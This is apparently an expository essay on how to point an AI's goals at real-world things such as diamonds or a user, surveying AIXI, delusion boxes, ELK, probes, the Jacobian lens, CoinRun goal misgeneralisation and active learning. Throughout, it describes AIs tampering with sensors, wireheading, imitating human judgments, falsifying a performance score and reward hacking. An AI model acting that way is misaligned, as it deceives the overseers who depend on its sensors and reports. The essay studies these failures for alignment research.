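The article begins with AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every program that could be turning its actions into its observations, and gives more weight to shorter ones. A version called AIXI-tl considers only programs shorter than *l* bits that run in less than time *t*. The programmers know that each program's output predicts what AIXI's webcam will send next, but they don't know what anything inside the program means. One of the programs may contain a model of the world accurate down to the last atom, but there is no general rule for working out from it how many diamonds there are.

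In an extreme example from Arbital, a program might predict the webcam well by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and works out what the webcam will send. To count diamonds, the programmers would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation, decode its thoughts, and hope that it had thought about diamonds.

If the programmers give up on this and ask for pictures of diamonds, AIXI can build a machine that takes over its webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds.

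The programmers could instead fix the format of the world model in advance. In the article's example, they know about atoms but not what is inside them, as a chemist in 1900 might have. They restrict the AI to hypotheses in which the universe is a huge collection of indivisible atoms. Each atom has a type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The AI can then measure the amount of diamond in any future it imagines by counting the type 6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type 6 atoms. The article calls this agent AIXI-atomic.

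AIXI-atomic fails when it sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. Its hypotheses contain only indivisible atoms, so it can't conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. The simplest explanation left is that an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear and quantum physics and sending the results to the webcam. The AI then tries to make diamonds in the imaginary universe that contains this computer. Nobody knows what that would lead it to do in the real universe, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds there.

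The article also describes this failure as an AI that cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon. An agent that gives universes made of quarks a probability of zero behaves like one that considers them possible but values them all equally, because nothing that might happen in such a universe affects either agent's choices.

Programmers today could write quantum physics into the format, but they would be betting that there is no deeper level of physics, and physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century. A sensible agent would redefine "carbon" when it learned about protons. According to Arbital, there was no known formula for translating a goal from one world model to the next in this way.

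A realistic AI would also use several levels of description. It would think about wings when designing an aeroplane, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when designing a reactor. When the article was written, nobody had proposed a theory of how to reason with probabilities across such levels, even one that assumed unlimited computing power. The gap matters because an AI is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers any new physics. The office AI might stop storing each user as a single object and store habits, accounts and faces separately instead. A goal that referred to the old object would then no longer refer to anything.

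The article's most hopeful proposal is to limit the AI to hypotheses in a language that people can read but that is still rich enough to describe any environment. One candidate is the dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram showing how each variable depends on others at the previous moment. In such a network it makes sense to ask what caused a picture of a diamond, but in an arbitrary program it may not. Ideally, the best hypothesis would already contain a category for diamond, and the programmers would know how to find it. But the best network might simulate some other program, which would be as hard to read as if the language had not been restricted.

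Even with a readable model, the programmers still have to find the right category, and the article considers several ways of doing this:

- **By description.** A program could search the model for things that are bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. It could repeat the search whenever the model changed, so nobody would need to know the category's number. This only works if the programmers can guess roughly how the model will represent carbon. The article suggests that an AI could find its own programmers like this, as the agents who caused its code to exist.
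- **As the cause of labelled data.** The programmers could show the AI pictures of diamonds and tell it that diamonds are whatever caused them. But every picture has many causes, including the lamp, the lens and the photographer. Arbital also describes a stranger problem, which it credits to Christiano. If the AI thinks that a distant superintelligence may be running simulations of AIs just like it, then the most probable cause of its pictures may be that superintelligence.
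- **By asking.** If several categories match, the AI could ask the programmers which one they meant. The article prefers this to pursuing a mixture of all the matches, but to ask the programmers the AI must first identify them.

The problem of many causes is worse when the target is a person. Fingers, a keyboard, an employer's request and a remote-access program may all cause the same line of text.

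The problem is an artifact of the example, according to comments at the end of the Arbital page. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it, which everyone agrees is a dead end for real goals. An AI that learns what "programmer" means from its perceptions can use the same method again when its physics changes, and its beliefs about what the word refers to might even adjust automatically. This is a good reply to the story about nuclear physics, because people did not lose track of carbon when they discovered protons. It is less convincing as a reply to the problem of finding anything in the model at all, since an AI that learns a word from perceptions must still learn that the word refers to the thing and not to the perceptions it usually causes. Getting agents to care about things in the world is still a real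 problem, according to the same comments.

### Goals about sensors and goals about the world

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made this problem precise with a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. Suppose the agent's goal is to receive reward signals between 0 and 1. It can use the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step, but otherwise earns an average of *r*, which is less than 1. If *P* is the probability that the box exists and works, then trying to use it is worth at least *P*, and ignoring it is worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*). With *r* = 0.8, the agent is sure to prefer the box once *P* is above about 0.83. The agent can bring *P* arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring, so it will end up using the box.

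Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed to calculate the agent's utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the environment from everything it has done and observed. It then scores the state of the environment according to the model. Since it can't be certain of that state, it takes an average over the possibilities:

*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*)

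Here *h* is the history of actions and observations, *q* is the learned model, and *z* is one possible history of the model's hidden states.

He tested the idea on a very small environment with three true-or-false variables. The agent can see two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. The variables normally repeat a cycle of seven combinations, but at every step there is a 1% chance that one of them flips. Two variables can't produce a cycle of seven, so the agent can work out that a hidden third one exists. The agent also has a delusion box, which lets it set its own observations. Using the box would cut it off from the two visible variables, and the random flips would gradually make its guesses worse. An agent that is 90% sure of the hidden variable expects 0.9 points per guess, compared with 0.5 for one that has no idea, so the agent doesn't use the box.

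Hibbard acknowledges that he gives examples and does not prove that a whole class of agents would avoid delusion. His argument also depends on the environment having random events. Without them, an agent that has learned the model can predict everything without looking, so it gains nothing by keeping its senses accurate.

The goal in the paper has to refer to the hidden variable, but the programmers can't name that variable in advance because the agent has not yet learned a model that contains it. They instead describe it as the environment variable that the agent can't observe, and the agent looks for a match once it has learned a model. Exactly one variable matches in this environment, but another environment might have none or several. If there were none, the agent would have to give up or keep learning in the hope of finding one.

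Hibbard expects the same method to work for people. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, where the description of John Smith might include his name, address, photographs and recordings. This seems reasonable for a goal about one well-documented man, but the paper assumes that an algorithm can match such a description to a structure in the model and does not discuss how. The algorithm would still have to solve the problem of ontology identification. For example, it would have to distinguish John Smith from a good recording of his voice, which would also match the description.

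In a later paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard has the designers list every human alive when the AI starts to act, and the AI serves the people on that list. This avoids a definition of "human", and because the list is fixed before the AI acts, the AI has no motive to create new humans who are easier to please. If the designers want to update the list later, Hibbard suggests that the people already on it could decide by consensus who else is human. This is an attractive way to handle brain emulations and other disputed cases because it leaves the decision to people. The AI must still connect each name on the list to the right part of its model.

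*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives a more everyday example, in which engineers want an AI to put a sandwich in a room. They train it with a camera, a set of scales and a human who presses a button whenever there is food. The AI could satisfy all three with a rock of the right weight and a printed photograph of a sandwich, as long as the human is fooled too. This strategy fits the training data as well as making a sandwich does. Better sensors would be harder to fool, but a more capable AI would find better ways to fool them.

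They suggest starting from a state *G* in which there is certainly a sandwich in the room, because the AI has watched a human put it there. The AI should then bring about states similar to *G*. To measure similarity, it summarises each state *S* as a short list of numbers, φ(*S*), and assigns the state a utility of −‖φ(*S*) − φ(*G*)‖², so that states with summaries further from that of *G* score lower. Everything then depends on the summary. Taylor and colleagues compare three states:

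- In state *A*, there is a real sandwich in the room.
- In state *B*, there is a rock on the scales and a photograph in front of the camera.
- In state *C*, the AI has unplugged its sensors and connected itself to a virtual reality that contains a sandwich.

*A* and *B* look the same now, but moving the camera would reveal the photograph, so a summary that helps predict future observations should distinguish them. It need not distinguish *A* from *C*, because a perfect virtual reality produces the same observations as a real sandwich whatever the AI does next.

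To deal with *C*, they suggest a summary that can change only slowly. Just before the AI enters the virtual reality, it can still look around and see there is no sandwich. Suppose its summary at that moment is 10 units from the summary of *A* and can move at most 1 unit per step. The summary of *C* is then at least 9 units from *A*'s, so *C* scores badly.

This is ingenious, but it would need a lot of work, as Taylor and colleagues accept. An AI that stayed in the virtual reality might drift towards the summary of *A* over many steps. Also, a human who puts down a real sandwich changes the room quickly, and a slow summary would reflect that change late. For an AI that has to find its user, the mannequin corresponds to *B*, since anyone who walked around the desk would notice it. A convincing fake video feed is closer to *C*.

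### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI capable of fooling its sensors probably has some internal record of what is really happening, but neither approach uses this fact. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published by the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get that information out. They imagine engineers who train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then search for actions that lead to good-looking futures. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, and the model may contain the information that they do. *ARC's first technical report*, which announces the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and notes that this is closely related to ontology identification.

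The natural approach is to train a *reporter*, a second system that reads the prediction model's internal state and answers questions in English. People watch videos, answer the questions, and train the reporter to give the same answers. But two very different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* finds the part of the model that represents the thing in question and reports what that part contains. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video.

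Suppose the question is whether a diamond is still in a vault:

| What happens | Answer of a person watching the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond sits on its stand in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it out past the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph in front of the lens | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training videos are all like those in the first two rows, both reporters get every answer right. Adding videos like the one in the third row makes matters worse, because the labellers are fooled and write "yes", so training penalises the direct translator's correct answer. If someone explains the trick to the labellers, the human simulator can learn to imitate people who know about that trick, but it will still fail on the next trick. Labellers' ordinary mistakes also favour the simulator, because the direct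 translator's correct answers don't match the wrong labels.

The same applies to the instruction about the person at the computer. If the engineers ask a human simulator whether the user is at the desk, its answer will be what they would conclude from the webcam.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) describes the two reporters in terms of Bayesian networks. The AI and the human each have a network of variables that reflects the same reality, and ARC assumes that a direct translation between the networks exists. A search for any mapping that fits the data may instead find one that translates only the observations and fills in everything else by reasoning as the human would.

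One proposed solution rewards reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer for every hidden situation that looks the same on video, whereas a direct translator's answers change with the hidden facts. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explain how a reporter could get around this. It could use the prediction model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a human would consider possible. Its answers would then vary as much as desired, but they would have no connection to what the model represents. If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, this variant will be too.

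These counterexamples show that human answers alone would not rule out a human simulator, but ARC deliberately looks for the worst case, so a real network might not learn one. Whether real networks represent the truth in a form that is easy to read is an empirical question.

### Looking inside trained networks

The usual tool for reading a network is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to extract one piece of information from the network's internal activity. Mallen, Belrose and colleagues (2023) tested probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* by training language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes on the middle layers could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one, so the models' internal states evidently contained the truth in an accessible form. But the researchers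 could check the probes only because they already knew the right answers.

Probes have since done well in more realistic tests. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive text, then applied them to a large language model in situations such as hiding insider trading. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of unrelated conversations, a probe detected 95–99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still did not consider probes reliable enough to defend against deception.

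A probe finds whatever separates its training examples. A probe trained to detect people might detect human shapes instead if the examples included no mannequins. A probe can also pick up information that the network encodes but never uses, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A goal needs to be connected to a concept that affects what the AI does.

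Their own method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the effects of a network's internal states. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers calculate how a small change to *h* at layer ℓ changes the corresponding numbers at the final layer, and average the result over positions in the text and a thousand prompts:

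*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

This gives, for each word in the model's vocabulary, a direction in the numbers at layer ℓ that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later on. For example, when the model's state lies strongly along the direction for "spider", the model is ready to talk about spiders, whether or not it does. Unlike probes, the lens needs no labelled examples.

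The researchers then tested whether these directions affect what the model does. They asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to think of a sport and name it. The direction for "soccer" was active just before the answer. When they replaced it with an equal amount of the direction for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby". Across many categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers also split the model's full representation of each concept into the part that the lens directions could describe and the remainder. Swapping the first part worked in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder worked in only 5%, even though the remainder made up about 93% of the representation's variance.

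Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes similar swaps in the middle of the model's reasoning. When the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" correctly changed the answers to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency. This is the best evidence so far that a network can have something like a single concept of a thing, which many of its processes use. If the network had a separate copy of the concept for each kind of question, the same edit could not have changed all four answers.

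Another experiment shows why a goal attached to such a concept might not control everything the AI does. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal state. Claude then said that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Claude evidently also represented the language in another form, which the edit did not change. An office AI might similarly use one representation of its user to answer who the user is and another to decide whose commands to carry out. Engineers who found the first might wrongly think that it controlled the AI's behaviour.

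The lens has other limits that matter for finding a particular person. Gurnee and colleagues built it around single words and word fragments, and they expect their extensions to longer phrases to need improvement. "The person at this computer" is a long phrase. The lens also produces an unordered list, so if it shows "user", "script" and "typing", a reader can't tell whether the model represents the user or the script as doing the typing. Some of its results make no sense to a human reader, and the researchers do not claim that watching these directions is enough to detect every dangerous plan.

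The directions are also named after words the model is disposed to produce. A direction called "person" is active when the model is disposed to produce that word, which can happen when no person is there. The lens still differs from a human simulator, because it often reveals things that the model leaves out of its output. In Anthropic's example, "manipulation" became active as Claude typed false figures into a file to falsify a performance score. But nobody has tested whether the lens would reveal that the diamond was missing in a case where every human observer believed it was there.

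Researchers have also tested whether reading a network's internal activity helps predict what it will do. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated system called CHIVE, built for this purpose. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, a model made a coding error, apparently because the parameter names were misleading. Renaming the parameters tests that explanation.

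The researchers then showed other AIs the transcript and asked them to predict how likely a particular edit was to change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also use one of three tools that read the first model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even after attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better. The tools usually described the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were often already visible in the transcript. The tools almost never indicated that the feature caused the behaviour.

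This evidence is limited because most of the behaviours were simple and the tools did not include the Jacobian lens. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools may work better on sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader. They still recommend treating causal claims based on such readings as only suggestive until someone tests them with an experiment.

The causal claim is the one that matters for a pointer. A tool might report that the office AI's state contains "user", "keyboard" and "command", but all three would be active whether the AI obeys the user or the keyboard. To tell which it obeys, engineers would have to change the situation, for instance by having a script type the commands while the user objects from across the room. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the training also helped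 with kinds of edit it had not included. Engineers might one day ask an AI trained this way what it would do if a mannequin were in the chair. They could check its answer by putting a mannequin there, but they could not run the same check with a substitute that fooled them too.

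## What data does the learning need?

Engineers who want an AI to recognise the person at a computer need two kinds of data. The AI builds its world model by learning to predict what comes next in unlabelled data, such as webcam footage, keystrokes and text. Labelled data, such as photographs marked "human" or "not human", selects one concept in that model. A written description can also do this if the AI understands the language. A camera can collect unlabelled data all day without help, but labelling takes a person's time. Poorly chosen labelled examples can connect the goal to the wrong concept.

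A few labels may be enough if the AI already has the concept. Two- and three-year-olds learn words like "dog" from a few examples, often without being shown what isn't a dog, even though each example fits many meanings. A child who hears "dog" as a Dalmatian called Max runs past could take it to mean all dogs, all animals, all spotted things, Max himself or the front half of a dog, among many other possibilities listed in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007). The paper also describes a 1978 experiment by Carey and Bartlett, in which an adult showed children a blue tray and an olive green one and asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many of the children worked out that "chromium" meant olive green, and about half still remembered this some five weeks later.

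Children hear far too few examples of a word to pick out its meaning from all the possible sets of objects in the world. They must already sort things into something like dogs, trees and people, so that they only have to match a new word to one of these groups. If humans are a natural latent, an AI could likewise learn a category for them from unlabelled data. But when there are few labels, what the AI learns from them depends mostly on the categories it already has. An AI that had a category for woody plants but none for trees might see ten oaks and pines labelled "tree" and conclude that a rose bush is also a tree.

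### How many labels?

Learning theory gives a rough number. Suppose a learner has a finite set *H* of possible rules for telling humans from other things, and one of the rules is correct. The learner picks any rule that agrees with all of its labelled examples. It wants a rule that is wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases, and it accepts a probability δ of ending up with a worse one. According to IISc's *Lecture-06*, from a course at the Indian Institute of Science, the following number of examples *m* is enough:

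*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Lecture notes from the University of Illinois sketch the proof. If a rule is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases, the chance that it gets all *m* random examples right is at most (1 − ε)^*m*. There are at most |*H*| rules this bad, so the chance that any of them gets all *m* right is at most |*H*|(1 − ε)^*m*. The formula gives an *m* large enough to bring this below δ.

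For example, suppose *H* contains every rule that takes exactly 1,000 bits to write down, about the length of a 125-character message. Then *H* has 2^1000 rules, and ln|*H*| is about 693. If ε and δ are both 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, and the learner needs about 69,800 examples. A company could easily collect that many labelled photographs. If unlabelled data had already narrowed the choice to 1,000 concepts, the learner would need only about 1,150 labelled examples.

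All this assumes that one of the rules is exactly right. Without that assumption, a formula in lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin replaces 1/ε with 1/(2ε²), which raises the number of examples needed for 2^1000 rules to about 3.5 million. The guarantee is also weaker, because it is only that the chosen rule's error on new cases will probably be at most one percentage point higher than its error on the examples.

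Both guarantees cover only new cases that come from the same source as the training examples. If all 69,800 photographs show ordinary offices, the learner may end up with a rule that is 99% accurate there and wrong about every mannequin. Even if a few mannequins appear, a rule could get them all wrong and still be 99% accurate. The guarantees also don't cover a mannequin that someone puts in the chair to fool the AI, because that person didn't pick the case at random.

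### Learning from positive examples

Xu and Tenenbaum use the *size principle* to account for how children learn words without negative examples, which the formula doesn't explain. Suppose a speaker picks examples at random from the things a word applies to. If the word applies to *K* things, any particular series of *n* examples has probability 1/*K*^*n*. A narrow meaning that fits all the examples therefore makes them more probable than a broad meaning does, and its advantage grows with every example.

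In an example from Xu and Tenenbaum, somebody points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The word could mean any dog. If the next three feps are also Dalmatians, it probably means Dalmatians, because four dogs picked at random would rarely all be of that breed. The extra examples make "dog" much less likely without ruling it out. Adults and four-year-olds both generalised this way in their experiments.

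The same reasoning applies to an AI that is learning the word "human". Imagine a pool of 125 human-shaped things: 80 adults, 20 children and 25 mannequins. The AI sees 20 examples of humans, who all happen to be adults. The table compares how probable these examples are under three meanings of the word, with "human-shaped" set to 1. The last column shows how the comparison changes if one of the 20 is a child.

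| Meaning | Things it covers | 20 adults | 19 adults and a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | 80 | about 7,500 | 0 |
| Human | 100 | about 87 | about 87 |
| Human-shaped | 125 | 1 | 1 |

The 20 adults favour "human" over "human-shaped" by (125/100)^20, or about 87 to 1. The AI can learn this without seeing a mannequin labelled "not human". But the examples also favour "adult human" over "human" by (100/80)^20, which is also about 87 to 1. If the AI started with equal probabilities for the three meanings, it now gives "human" a probability of only about 1%. This is reasonable, because 20 random humans from this pool would include four children on average, and the chance of no children is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. A single child among the examples rules out "adult human" and raises the probability of "human" to almost 99%.

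The AI's initial expectations could also solve the problem. If it started out believing that "human" was several hundred times more likely than "adult human" to be what a speaker means, the 20 adults would not be enough to make it favor "adult human". A learner needs some expectations of this kind. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if it considered every possible set of objects equally likely to be a word's meaning, the best hypothesis would always be the set containing only the examples, so it would never apply a word to anything new.

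The assumption that somebody picked the examples at random fails more easily. Suppose the photographs come from staff passes. Children don't have staff passes, so their absence from the photographs isn't evidence about what "human" means. An AI that applied the size principle anyway would wrongly exclude children. An AI that knew where the photographs came from would avoid this mistake, but it would also lose its reason to exclude mannequins, since they don't have staff passes either. It would then need a correctly labelled photograph of a mannequin, or a strong expectation that words refer to living things rather than shapes.

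### When something never varies

Arbital's *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity* argues that a learned concept covers only the kinds of variation that appear in the data. In its example, 18 things matter but only 17 of them differ between the positive and negative examples, so the learner can't find out about the eighteenth. The article is about whether an AI could learn the word "right" well enough to obey "do the right thing", but the same problem applies to learning what users and computers are. If the user, the user's chair and the user's account appear together in every recording, labels can't show which of the three is the user. If every labelled computer is a laptop, the labels can't show whether a virtual machine is a computer.

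A commenter whose reply is printed under the article calls its arguments weak and doubts that the complexity of human values matters much, because a more complicated concept would need proportionally more data but would not be a different kind of problem. The formula for *m* supports this. A rule that takes twice as many bits to write down has about twice the ln|*H*|, so it needs about twice as many examples. But this holds only for cases like the ones in training. If the eighteenth thing never varies in the training data, more examples from the same source won't help.

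According to the reply's better argument, Arbital describes an AI that scores every outcome by how right it is and then looks for the one with the highest score. People instead have an incomplete set of tentative views, some of which can be very firm, such as the view that one should respect other people's autonomy. An AI that worked the way people do would have less reason to seek out the strange situations in which the missing eighteenth thing matters, so the gap in its concept would do less harm. Even so, the writer agrees that many people are too optimistic about this working by default. Arbital does say that an AI with a complete predictive model of a human might be able to learn the boundaries from examples, if it could also ask about ambiguous cases.

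### The agent that ran past the coin

When two things always go together in training, a learner may pursue the wrong one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only thing that scores points. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

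*CoinRun* (2023) gives figures for a similar agent, which trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. It picked up the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent used to measure how often a player gets the coin in passing. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It had trained on a huge variety of levels, but the coin was at the end of all of them.

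A little of the right kind of variation made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level could collect coins anywhere. This suggests that the engineers may need only a few mannequins in their data, not one of every kind. However, there was no general rule for how much variation is enough. In a maze game where the goal was a piece of cheese, the agent kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training.

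In another maze experiment, an agent trained with a yellow diagonal line as its goal, then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Neither choice was obviously right, because "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" fit the training equally well. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials because the network's own tendencies favoured colour over shape. An AI trained only on living users might likewise generalise by shape or by behaviour, and its designers might not know which until they tested it.

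The CoinRun agent learned two different goals at once. One part of it chose actions, and another estimated how good the current situation was. The estimates were highest when the agent stood just in front of the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials, so the part that chose actions had evidently learned to keep moving right. Engineers who read only the estimates would have got the agent's goal wrong.

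One possible remedy is to change what training rewards. Ordinary training maximises the average score, so a rare level has little effect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to minimise the largest expected *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, across different distributions of levels. An agent that ignores misplaced coins has a large regret on levels where the coin is misplaced, even if such levels are rare. The method gave promising results but did not prevent goal misgeneralisation in every case. It also can't help with mannequins if the training environment cannot produce one. The agent in *CoinRun* that did learn to go for the coin used a different method, which was to keep learning in the test levels without any information about reward. Unlabelled data from a new situation can therefore sometimes reveal that two things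 no longer occur together.

Language models can also learn the wrong concept, even though they already have most human concepts before anybody trains them on a particular task. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment very like CoinRun, in which the correct answer to every multiple-choice question in a biased training set was A. Every label was right, but the model learned to choose answers by their position. The paper also describes a 2023 experiment in which the examples in a prompt always had A as the answer. Models then wrote plausible arguments for A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. So the engineers can't rely on a model's explanations to reveal which concept it has learned.

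Training on narrow data can also affect a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the data. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises work on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on bad examples from a single area, such as harmful advice, behaves badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues published on this effect in *Nature* in January 2026. These models seem to generalise too broadly, from one kind of bad answer to a bad character, unlike a CoinRun agent, which generalises too narrowly from "get the coin" to "go right". An engineer who labelled examples of obedience to one user might similarly teach the model something broader about obedience.

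Researchers still can't reliably say when this will happen. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) says little is understood about how such extra training affects performance on unfamiliar inputs, and cites conflicting results. Some studies found that it distorted what a model had already learned, while others found that the trained models performed well on unfamiliar data. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) is one of the newer attempts to forecast how a model will behave in situations unlike its training.

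### Can a narrow set of examples be enough?

Because engineers can label only the cases that they can judge, alignment researchers have debated whether any automatic method could guarantee correct answers in harder ones. In this debate, *automated ontology identification* means a method that starts with a model that predicts well and people's answers to some easy cases, and then finds a reporter that can answer the same question from the model's internal state. The reporter has to meet two requirements:

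- *Safety*: it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", although it may answer "no" when the true answer is "yes".
- *Generalisation*: it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

A method that met these modest-sounding requirements could be used repeatedly. Suppose the question is whether a human is at the computer. The engineers start with well-lit videos and get a reporter that is also right about some dark ones. Because its "yes" is always right, they can add those dark videos to the labelled examples and run the method again, perhaps on a new model that has also learned from sound. They keep all the reporters and accept a "yes" from any of them. Since no reporter gives a false "yes", neither does the collection. If the engineers can always find another model that contains useful information, they can repeat the process until it answers every case correctly. A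 small set of easy videos would then be enough to determine what counts as a human in every possible situation.

The people who make this argument think this conclusion is too good to be true, because how people extend a concept to strange cases depends on what they value. In their example, a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy but starves, because its new body can't use any food on Earth. The same operation would make no difference to a diamond that someone wanted to keep in a vault, and moving or rotating the dog would do it no harm. An AI that had seen only ordinary dogs would need to know that reflection is different from rotation, and that reflection matters for dogs but not for diamonds. It is hard to see where the AI could have learned this, because the easy examples contained nothing about what people want from dogs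 or diamonds.

They conclude that no method can meet both requirements using a finite set of examples from a narrow range of cases. They don't claim to have a formal proof, and they haven't shown that the repeated process would ever reach its end point. They also leave open whether people could identify concepts in a model by studying it piece by piece.

Several readers objected. One pointed out that the argument begins with questions that have a clear answer in every case, but ends with cases where the question itself is unclear. If these strange cases were in the set from the start, then it was already a huge assumption that one could always find another useful model, so the strange consequence isn't surprising. Another reader thought that the reporter could just answer "ambiguous". An AI protecting a diamond doesn't have to decide whether a diamond is still the same one after somebody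 has taken it apart and rebuilt it, because it can choose a plan in which nobody takes the diamond apart. A third argued that some extensions are certainly safe, such as anything that follows logically from the examples, so the process might stop at a set of answers larger than the easy set but still limited.

But an AI also needs to know a lot about people's values to recognise that a case is ambiguous. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would say without hesitation that the reflected dog is healthy.

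For the office AI, the objections seem stronger than the argument. Whether a living human is typing usually has a clear answer, even when a faked video hides it from everybody. The engineers mostly need the AI to get those cases right, and they can do without an answer about brain emulations if the AI recognises that it doesn't have one. But the argument shows that examples alone can't guarantee correct answers in unfamiliar cases. The engineers would also need good reasons to believe, for instance, that the model represents living humans separately from things that look like them.

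### Asking when the examples don't settle it

An AI that detects that its examples don't settle a case could request an answer from a person. Taylor and colleagues call the problem of detecting this *inductive ambiguity identification*. They illustrate it with an old story about a neural network that the US Army supposedly built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did suspiciously well because it had learned to measure brightness. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day. A better system would have detected that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on a cloudy day and requested one. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them about a similar case in his laboratory, where a system learned to classify insects from microscope slides. Researchers had prepared the slides for different insects on different days, and the system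 was classifying them by the size of the bubbles.

In *active learning*, the system keeps all the rules that fit its examples so far and asks about a case on which they disagree. If "adult human", "human" and "human-shaped" all fit, it could ask about a child and a mannequin, and the two answers would identify the right one. If each question divided the remaining rules in half, 1,000 questions would find the right rule among 2^1000, while learning from random examples would take about 69,800 examples to find a rule that is only probably about right.

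But in practice the system may not be able to choose its questions, because it has to deal with whatever cases turn up. *Knows What It Knows* (KWIK) learning was designed for this situation. A KWIK learner gives an answer only when all its remaining rules agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know" and gets the answer from a human. In the simplest version, each human answer eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with *N* rules needs at most *N* − 1 human answers. If one of its rules is correct and the human answers are too, it makes no mistakes, even if the new cases are nothing like the old ones.

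The office AI needs this kind of guarantee, but getting it can take too many questions. Asking *N* − 1 questions is practical for three rules but not for 2^1000. According to Taylor and colleagues, efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple sets of rules, such as small finite sets. The guarantee also fails if none of the rules is correct. One version can handle some of these cases, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of features the rules use. Neural networks don't suit this approach well, because they don't keep a list of rules and often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

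The number of questions matters even more when a single mistake could be disastrous. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so an agent that is 99.9% safe on each decision has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions. They proved that in general an agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's way of deciding comes from a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are recoverable, the agent can ask less and less often and still do almost as well as the mentor in the long run.

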